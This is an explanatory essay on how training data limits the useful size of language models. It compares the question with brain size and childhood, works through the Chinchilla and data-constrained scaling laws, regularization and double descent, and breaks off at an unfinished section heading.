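# Whether training data, like childhood experience, limits the useful size of neural networks

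## The question and the terms it uses

Primates with large brains take a long time to grow up. One explanation, the need-to-learn hypothesis, is that a large brain is worth having only if the animal has years to learn skills. People who build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have similarly found that a larger network seems to need more training text before the extra size is useful. Humans have brains more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman likened this to building a bigger model and training it for longer.

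Language models get ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as children do, according to *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023), yet the human brain is not small. This complicates the comparison between training data and childhood experience. Either experience limits the useful size of a brain much less strictly than text limits that of a network, or words are the wrong thing to count. The answer also depends on what "limits" means, and explaining that requires some terms from machine learning.

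### A model with 4,192 parameters

The terms are easiest to follow on a very small model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one, *microgpt* (2026), that fits in 200 lines of Python. Its training data are 32,033 first names, such as "emma" and "olivia". After about a minute of training on a laptop, it produces new strings that could pass for names, such as "kamon" and "vialan". Commercial models use the same core procedure at a larger scale, with many refinements.

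A neural network turns an input into an output mostly by multiplying and adding, and the adjustable numbers it uses are its parameters. They start out random, and training changes them to store what the model learns. The network's size, N, is its number of parameters. microgpt has 4,192; GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 1.6 billion, and Karpathy puts modern models in the hundreds of billions. The programmer chooses the size before training starts. For example, microgpt represents each letter as a list of 16 numbers, and with lists of 32 it would have 14,528 parameters.

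Text enters the model as tokens. In commercial models, a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. microgpt has 27 distinct tokens, one for each letter and one that marks where a name begins and ends. For the name "emma", it therefore predicts five tokens in turn, the four letters and then the end marker, each from the tokens before it. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

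At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the loss on the last word depends on how much probability the model gave "chocolate" after seeing the first three words. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Before training, microgpt can only guess among 27 tokens, so its loss starts near ln 27, or 3.3. After 1,000 training steps, its loss is about 2.37, roughly as uncertain as an even choice among 11 tokens.

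Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about a finished AI system from its loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other methods in use are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A data limit on loss is therefore a limit on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and may or may not limit what the finished model can do.

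Each training step in microgpt takes one name, computes the loss, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all 4,192 parameters accordingly. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, making the prediction takes two operations (a multiplication and an addition), and finding the correction takes about four. A name provides about seven predictions on average, so the compute for 1,000 steps is about 6 × 4,192 × 7,100, or 180 million operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a model with more parameters has to be trained on fewer tokens.

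An epoch is one pass through all 32,033 names. Karpathy's 1,000 steps cover about 3% of an epoch, so each name is new to the model when its loss is computed, and that loss is a fair measure of how well the model does on names in general. This is no longer true once training repeats the list. Training for ten epochs instead of one would raise D tenfold but leave the amount of unique data, which counts each name once, unchanged.

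Suppose the list held only the first five names in Karpathy's example (emma, olivia, ava, isabella, sophia) and the program went over them thousands of times. The model's 4,192 parameters are plenty to store five names. Its loss on them would fall towards about 0.25, staying above zero only because a name's first letter can't be predicted from anything before it. The model would do badly on a new name such as "ben", giving "b" almost no probability as a first letter because none of the five names begins with it. This is called overfitting, and to detect it researchers hold some text back from training and measure the loss on that text.

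Regularization is any method that restrains overfitting. A common one, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it there, which an oddity in a single name is unlikely to do. Other methods work on the input. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for instance, studies the effect of hiding random tokens from the model during training. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists remedies for repeated text that include dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and combining the predictions of several models.

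### Synapses as parameters

Comparing neural networks with animal brains requires a biological counterpart to the parameter. The usual choice is the synapse, the junction through which one neuron passes signals to another. Synapses differ in strength, experience changes their strength, and much of what an animal learns is probably stored in those changes. Similarly, a parameter in a neural network sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training changes it.

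*Scale of the Human Brain*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives about 10¹¹ neurons and 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain has a few hundred trillion parameters. Beren Millidge's *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimates only 10 to 30 trillion. Millidge assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, the low end of the usual range, and treats the cerebellum as a small contributor because, although it holds most of the brain's neurons, nearly all of them have only about five synapses each. The two estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, and whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter is a separate question.

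A synapse may be equivalent to less or more than one parameter. Synapses are noisy and probably carry only a few bits each, fewer than the 32-bit numbers programmers have usually used to store parameters. But a synapse can change on a fast and a slow timescale at once, and the branches of a neuron may combine their inputs so that one synapse gates another. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, either. Millidge would be surprised if the estimate were wrong by more than a factor of 10 to 100, which is still a wide margin.

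A ratio such as tokens per parameter means little for a brain. Even among language models, it depends on the choice of units. An English text split into letters has about five times as many tokens as the same text split into words. Comparisons between brains are safer because they don't depend on how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. A human has more synapses than a chimpanzee, and a longer youth in which experience can set them.

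### What "data limits size" can mean

People who say that data limits the size of a model mean at least three different things by it.

The mildest limit is one set by the compute budget. The 180 million operations of Karpathy's run are enough to train 4,192 parameters on 1,000 names, or 14,528 parameters on about 290 names. If the larger model ends with the higher loss, that shows only that it was a poor use of that budget. It might well have the lower loss if it also got 1,000 names. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of limit in real language models. They called a pair of N and D compute-optimal if it has the lowest loss among all pairs that use the same compute. The rule of thumb people take from their work is about 20 tokens per parameter, which assumes that anyone with the compute to process more fresh text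 can get it. Testing for a budget limit requires comparing models at equal compute, by training a range of sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows, and finding the size with the lowest loss.

A developer may instead have compute to spare but no more text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* describes this case as increasingly important, because training compute is growing faster than the supply of natural language. The developer can then use extra compute only for more parameters or more epochs. In the example, the list stays at 32,033 names while the model grows. Going from 4,192 parameters to 14,528 probably helps. The next increase probably helps less, because a finite list of names can establish only so many patterns, and the loss approaches a minimum that adding parameters cannot lower. In this case, "limit" means that the gains shrink as the model grows.

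To find out how fast the gains shrink, researchers have to hold the unique data fixed, let compute vary, and measure the loss on held-out text as model size N increases. They also have to tune the number of epochs and the regularization separately for each size, or the curve may flatten just because the larger models had bad settings. Comparing models at equal compute cannot answer the question, because the larger models are trained on fewer tokens.

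The strongest claim is that, with the unique data fixed, adding parameters lowers the loss on held-out text only up to some size and then raises it. The mechanism would be overfitting, as with the five names. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for this to the formula for the loss, and the penalty is larger for larger models and scarcer data. Shrinking gains and harm can then be parts of the same curve. Each added parameter lets the model capture a little more of the pattern but also overfit a little more, and the loss starts to rise at the size where the added overfitting outweighs the gain.

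Testing whether a model can be too large for its data requires a fixed stock of text, unlimited compute and a check on the regularization. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025) studies the case of fixed text and unlimited compute. If heavier weight decay removes the upturn in held-out loss, the problem was the training recipe and the model was not too large for its data. If the upturn survives every method tried, the case for a hard limit is much stronger, though a new method could still overturn it. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting, but if both rise, something else has gone wrong in training.

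The useful size of a network is the size beyond which the gain from more parameters, given the data available, does not justify what must be given up for them, which varies by case. Under a fixed compute budget, a larger model can process less text in training. With fixed text and spare compute, a larger model requires more spending on chips and electricity, both in training and every time somebody uses it, so a rich developer and a poor one could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the useful size. Where extra parameters do harm, price does not matter, because nobody would want them even for free. An animal gives up energy to run its brain (about a fifth of the total in humans, by Shulman's figure), and a long youth adds to the risk that it dies before it breeds.

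These claims are easy to confuse, especially when the discussion turns to brains. In the same interview, Shulman remarked that "Chinchilla scaling", the rule Hoffmann and colleagues found and which is named after the model they trained, would suggest many millions of years of education for a brain of human size, and that animals are therefore badly under-trained. Shulman's explanation is that the risk of an early death compounds with every added year of youth, whereas the cost of more chips rises roughly in proportion to their number. Even setting aside the doubts about synapses, this is only a claim about how best to divide a given amount of learning effort between brain size and years of experience. If years could be added as easily as chips, the same effort would produce more learning with more years and fewer synapses. This does not imply that a smaller brain would learn as much from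 a childhood of the same length. That depends on how much extra size helps when experience is fixed, which equal-compute experiments do not measure.

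## How compute-optimal training ties model size to data

Early advice on dividing a compute budget favoured larger models over more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows a power law, falling by about 5% with each doubling of the number of parameters, as long as data and compute do not run short. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The researchers wrote that big models "may be more important than big data", and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute, and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should then make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens.

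Kaplan and colleagues also saw that this advice could not hold forever. They estimated that, to avoid overfitting, data should grow about fivefold for every eightfold growth in model size, which is much faster than they recommended increasing it. At about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, their predicted loss would be lower than a model could reach with that amount of data.

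Meanwhile, developers built very large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or less than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind thought these models were too large for the compute used to train them. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data.

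For the first estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For the second, they compared different sizes at equal compute, for nine budgets. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as size increased, and they took the size at the minimum as the best. For the third, they fitted a single formula to all the losses. The best size grew with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 in the three estimates, well below the C^0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. For a budget like Gopher's, the three estimates of the best size were 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters.

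They then built such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. By the 6 × N × D rule, training Gopher took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations and training Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10²³. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a large, mixed collection of text.

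The comparison was not perfectly clean, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly changed the tokenizer. They also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on some of the test passages. But they ran a smaller comparison at 10²¹ operations, using two networks of the same shape. A model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, ended with a lower loss than one of 4.7 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues would have chosen.

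### Deriving the best split

The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measurements. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

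Finding the best split takes a few lines of calculus. With a compute budget C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Putting that into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D back in gives a simple condition:

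αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Making the model 1% larger shrinks the size term by about α%, but it also leaves 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β%. At the best split these two changes cancel. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α equals β, model size and data both grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α) at any budget. If α were larger than β, the size term would shrink faster than the data term as N and D grew, so a developer would do better to spend more of each new budget on data. Hoffmann and colleagues published similar values for the two, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so ten times the compute calls for a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as many tokens.

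The algebra does not require the exponents to be equal. For language models, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both are about one third, which would leave only A and B to determine the ratio. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same kind of law to models trained on records of particle jets and finds that the best size grows only as C^0.21, so most of any increase in compute should go to data. Equal growth is therefore a finding about text and the networks trained on it, and it may not carry over to other learners, including brains.

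### What more parameters could have gained

The other published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or about 0.08, and the data term is 410.7/2,520, or about 0.16. Adding these to E gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Gopher's size term is smaller, at 0.05, but its data term is larger, at 0.25, so its predicted loss is 1.99.

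If DeepMind had kept the 1.4 trillion tokens but doubled Chinchilla's size, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.02. A tenfold increase in size would have lowered it by about 0.045, and even an infinitely large model would have lowered it by only 0.08, the whole size term. A drop of 0.08 means that the model gives the correct token about 8% more probability on geometric average. That drop is still larger than the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which is only about 0.06.

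The formula sets no limit on model size, because adding parameters always lowers the predicted loss, though each addition helps less. A model of 700 billion parameters trained on Chinchilla's data would have only two tokens per parameter, but its predicted loss would still be lower than Chinchilla's. The formula also cannot show overfitting from repeated text, because the training runs used to fit it repeated almost no text.

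More training text also helps only up to a point, because a model's loss cannot fall below E plus its size term. By the published constants, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss.

### How the numbers have held up

The third method had an error in it. Its constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size class needs about 70 tokens per parameter, while the first two methods, and Chinchilla itself, point to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, and fitted the formula again. They got

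L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

which gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. They found two causes for the discrepancy. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer, as the original team confirmed.

With the new constants, Chinchilla's size term is still about 0.08, but its data term falls from 0.16 to just under 0.08. The correction therefore barely changes the estimated gain from extra parameters but halves the estimated gain from extra data. The estimated size of the smallest model that could ever match Chinchilla also rises from about 3 billion parameters to about 11 billion, so such extrapolations are rough.

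The corrected formula also predicts that loss changes little near the best ratio of parameters to tokens. At Chinchilla's compute budget, a model half the best size trained on twice the tokens has a loss only about 0.005 higher. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by about 0.045 if all the increase goes to parameters, against 0.053 if it is split evenly between parameters and tokens. At a hundred times the compute, the reductions are 0.065 and 0.088. A developer can therefore miss the best ratio by a factor of several with little increase in loss, but growing only the model wastes more compute as the budget grows.

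Why had Kaplan and colleagues got such a different exponent? Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each adjustment to the parameters changes over training. Later work found other causes. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced a steep exponent, between 0.84 and 0.86, and then changed one thing at a time:

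- Counting the compute used by the network's last layer brought the exponent down to 0.70.
- Shortening warmup, the opening stretch in which adjustments gradually get larger, brought it to 0.60. The original warmup was so long that small models needed extra tokens just to get through it.
- Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, brought it only to 0.57.
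- Tuning the optimizer separately for each size brought it to about 0.50, even without that remedy.

Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Embeddings are a small part of a large model but can be more than half of a tiny one, so leaving them out makes model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, they got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. In both explanations, the steep exponent comes from how the original study treated its small models, and both support growing model size and data roughly equally.

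The 20-to-1 ratio has held up in other checks. The parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15% from those computed from its description of the networks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) refitted the formula under three interpretations of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time, as reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*.

Some other scaling studies give weaker evidence because they trained every model at one ratio of tokens to parameters. If D is always 20N and the exponents are equal, the formula simplifies to E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α. The measurements then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately, so they cannot show how much of the loss comes from too few parameters and how much from too little data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues,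 2026) checked 24 published designs and found that 13 covered too narrow a range of ratios to separate the two effects well. The Chinchilla runs covered a wide enough range, from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

A deeper doubt concerns the plus sign between the two terms. Because the formula just adds them, doubling a model from 70 to 140 billion parameters gains the same amount whether it trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. The only thing tying size to data is the budget. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that it is wrong. Extra parameters gain more when there is more data. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

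L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The main fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45 and predicted the loss more accurately than the Chinchilla formula, especially for models trained on very many or very few tokens per parameter. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, so the old formula did about as well there.

This makes the figure of 0.08 less certain, because it assumes an infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of text, and the old formula is least accurate in such lopsided cases. It also means that scarce data directly reduces the value of extra parameters, even for a developer with unlimited compute. But Videau and colleagues keep the Chinchilla formula's other main feature, that adding parameters never raises the predicted loss.

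### Why developers went far past 20 tokens per parameter

The 20-to-1 ratio takes only training compute into account, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards. Each token that a model reads or writes in use takes about 2N operations, so the total bill is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

A smaller model uses less compute for each token it processes after training, and longer training can make up for its size. By the corrected formula, a model of 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, would reach the same loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. The savings would offset the extra training compute after the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users, which a popular model can easily do.

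Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated the model size and amount of training data that minimize total compute, for training and use, at many levels of demand. For example, a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use, can cut total compute by 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data.

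Such plans only work if small models keep learning for that long. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on fresh text. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones showed no plateau at the ratios tested, up to 1,000. However, the gains were smaller than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict, so a developer who relies on such a formula will overestimate the gains from very long training.

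The table shows how much practice has changed. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) from 2025.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
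| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 210 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 |

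The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The compute needed to train and run these models depends on the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, rather than on the total. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) therefore states the trade-off between training compute and running compute in active parameters.

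Kimi K2's ratio of 15 training tokens per total parameter isn't directly comparable to Chinchilla's 20, which comes from models that use every parameter on every token. Kimi K2 uses only some of its parameters on each token, and it has 480 training tokens for each parameter active at a time. Its design also loosens the tie between size and data. Adding experts makes the model larger without adding much compute per token, so the developer doesn't have to give up training tokens to stay within the same compute budget. The main drawbacks are higher memory use and diminishing returns from additional parameters.

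Developers often train a whole family of models on the same text, which gives the smallest models the highest ratios of tokens to parameters. A high ratio is therefore not always the result of a calculation about running costs. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of five Romanian-first models, ranges from 22 tokens per parameter at 6 billion parameters to 791 at 160 million, but both ratios work out to about 130 billion tokens.

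### How better data changes the ratio

Suppose a model learns as much from each token of carefully chosen text as from q tokens of ordinary text. The data term becomes B/(qD)^β, and if the exponents are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is divided by q. If q is 2, a developer should train a larger model with the same compute, using about 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that models trained on higher-quality data needed fewer tokens per parameter. In *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) added data quality to a scaling law by replacing the number of tokens with "effective training tokens". They scored text for how diverse it was and, using another model, how synthetic it seemed. Across more than 200 small models, the law's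 predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on eight reasoning tasks.

But q may be too simple a description of quality. Better text can also be more predictable, or easier for a small network to model, which would change E and A as well as the data term. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for several methods of selecting web text, with no clear difference between methods. Selection can evidently improve a model without changing how large it should be.

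The best model size also depends on the kind of text. For Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a best size of 73 billion parameters on web pages (about 18 tokens per parameter) and 59 billion on computer code (about 27). Videau and colleagues found that, as compute grows, the best ratio falls in one of their two sets of runs and rises in the other.

The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the tokenizer. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), it changes when each token holds more text, while the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant.

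## What extra parameters gain when the data are fixed

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much extra epochs and parameters help when a developer has no new text. They trained more than 400 models, from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs.

Repeating data did little harm at first. When an 8.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 178 billion tokens, its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher with four epochs over 44 billion unique tokens than with all fresh tokens. Beyond about 16 epochs, the gains from further repetition faded quickly, and in some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training.

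### Effective data and effective parameters

To put this into the Chinchilla formula, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with effective data, D′, the number of fresh tokens that would lower the loss as much as the repeated ones do:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Each extra epoch is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. As R grows, the exponential approaches zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + R*), or 16 times the unique data. By this formula, 100 million tokens can never be worth more than 1.6 billion fresh ones, however many times a model trains on them.

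They treated parameters in the same way:

N′ = U_N + U_N × R_N* × (1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))

Here U_N is the compute-optimal size for the unique data, and R_N is the excess size as a multiple of U_N, so a model five times as large as U_N has R_N = 4. They estimated R_N* at about 5.3, which caps effective parameters at 6.3 times U_N. For 100 million tokens they put U_N at about 7 million, so a model of any size would have at most about 44 million effective parameters.

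In the experiments on 100 million tokens, the best models were much larger than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. The lowest loss came at around 20 to 60 times the compute-optimal number of parameters, or 140 to 420 million, and around 20 to 60 epochs. That loss was less than half that of the compute-optimal model after one epoch, though reaching it took thousands of times the compute. Past that point, more parameters or more epochs made the loss rise again. The formula can't reproduce this rise because D′ and N′ only grow. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately left it out because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

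### Larger models or more epochs

Because R_N* is smaller than R*, the formula implies that excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advised spending extra compute mainly on more epochs. In one large test, with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula recommended did reach a lower loss.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, partly from the same data. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken their basic Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, but those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs. Refitted constants explained 99% and raised R_N* from 5.3 to 3,294. With the new constants, excess parameters lost almost no value, and the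 formula's optimum shifted toward larger models and fewer epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models each formula recommended. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the original Muennighoff formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model's loss was 0.09 lower. Larger models also had lower loss in the other two comparisons, but none of the three used more than 500 million unique tokens, so the 25-billion-token test still leaves some doubt.

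The overfitting penalty in their formula depends heavily on weight decay. A model with 250 million parameters, trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens, has a penalty of about 0.135 at the usual weight decay of 0.1. Doubling the model's size multiplies the penalty by about 2.5. Raising the weight decay to 1.0 cuts it to about 0.04.

The fitted constants also give the size beyond which extra parameters raise the predicted loss. For eight epochs over 200 million tokens, predicted loss is lowest at about 260 million parameters with the usual weight decay and at about 580 million with the stronger setting. Since changing one training setting more than doubles this size, the limit can't depend on the data alone. However, the stronger weight decay raises the loss of models that see each token only once.

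### Unlimited compute, 200 million tokens

*Pre-training under infinite compute* took regularization further. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 200 million tokens of web text. They first tried what they called the standard recipe, tuning the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size but leaving weight decay at 0.1. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, and the lowest loss they reached with this recipe was about 3.75.

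They then tuned weight decay too, adjusting the settings until no single change helped. The largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Now every increase in size lowered the loss, and the results for the four sizes followed a simple law:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions

The table shows the settings they chose and the loss the law gives at each size. The last two rows extend the law to sizes they did not train.

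| Parameters | Epochs | Weight decay | Loss by the fitted law | Distance above 3.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 3.78 | 0.346 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 3.60 | 0.171 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 3.51 | 0.084 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 3.47 | 0.035 |
| 2.8 billion | – | – | 3.45 | 0.017 |
| 14 billion | – | – | 3.43 | 0.003 |

Growth beyond 1.4 billion parameters could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.035, or about 3.6% more probability on the correct token. The first doubling would give half of that reduction. The estimate is rough, because the law has three constants fitted to only four data points, and repeating the runs with different random seeds moved the floor of 3.43 by up to 0.02. Still, only a large error would make the remaining gain important.

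Adding text would have helped much more than adding parameters. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the floors. On that curve, going from 200 to 400 million tokens lowers the floor by about 0.22, six times the improvement still available from increasing model size without limit.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same result from a separate set of runs. They trained a well-regularized model of 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and got a loss of 3.35. Their formula predicts a loss of 3.31 for an infinitely large model trained on the same text, and doubling the text lowers that figure by 0.25. Like Videau and colleagues, they found that large models gain more from extra text than small ones do.

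In this setting, the useful size of a model is far above the compute-optimal size. For 200 million tokens, the compute-optimal size under the 20-to-1 rule is 10 million parameters. By the fitted law, a model must be about 50 times that size to come within 0.1 of the loss floor, and about 500 times that size to come within 0.01.

### Double descent

Double descent partly explains why extra size does harm at one weight decay and not at another. In this pattern, as a model grows on fixed data, its error on new examples may fall, then rise to a peak, then fall again. The peak comes near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example.

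Linear regression gives the simplest case. Suppose there are n noisy examples and p parameters, the inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and the fitting method picks the smallest parameters that fit the data as well as possible. The noise in the examples then adds an expected error of

- σ² × p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1
- σ² × n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

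where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 100 examples, the added error is about 1.0 × σ² at 50 parameters, 24 × σ² at 95, 25 × σ² at 105, 1.0 × σ² again at 200, and 0.11 × σ² at 1,000.

Near 100 parameters, essentially one setting of the parameters fits all the examples, noise included, and it usually involves huge positive and negative values that nearly cancel on the training examples but not on new ones. With 1,000 parameters, many settings fit perfectly, and the method can pick one with small values. (The full error has another part, from patterns the model fails to learn, which these formulas leave out.)

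Weight decay addresses the cause directly by penalizing large parameter values. For regression problems of this kind, theorists have shown that if weight decay is tuned optimally for each model size, the peak vanishes and expected error never rises as the model grows. Intuitively, a large model can always match a smaller one if its extra parameters are set to zero, so with good enough regularization it should never perform worse.

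No such proof exists for language models, and ordinary weight decay shrinks all parameters instead of switching off the surplus ones. The evidence so far is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, loss kept falling as models grew, but they searched for the best settings separately at every size. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tried to predict good settings for large runs from small ones. They found that the best weight decay rises by about a third when the model doubles in size, rises by more than half when the number of epochs doubles, and falls by almost half when the unique data doubles. Their predictions worked much better than a fixed weight decay, but at the largest budgets the loss of a single model still began to rise. They suspect that these runs were too far outside the range of their small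 ones. The harm from excess size therefore looks avoidable, but avoiding it on a run too expensive to repeat is harder than these small experiments suggest.

### Several models instead of one larger model

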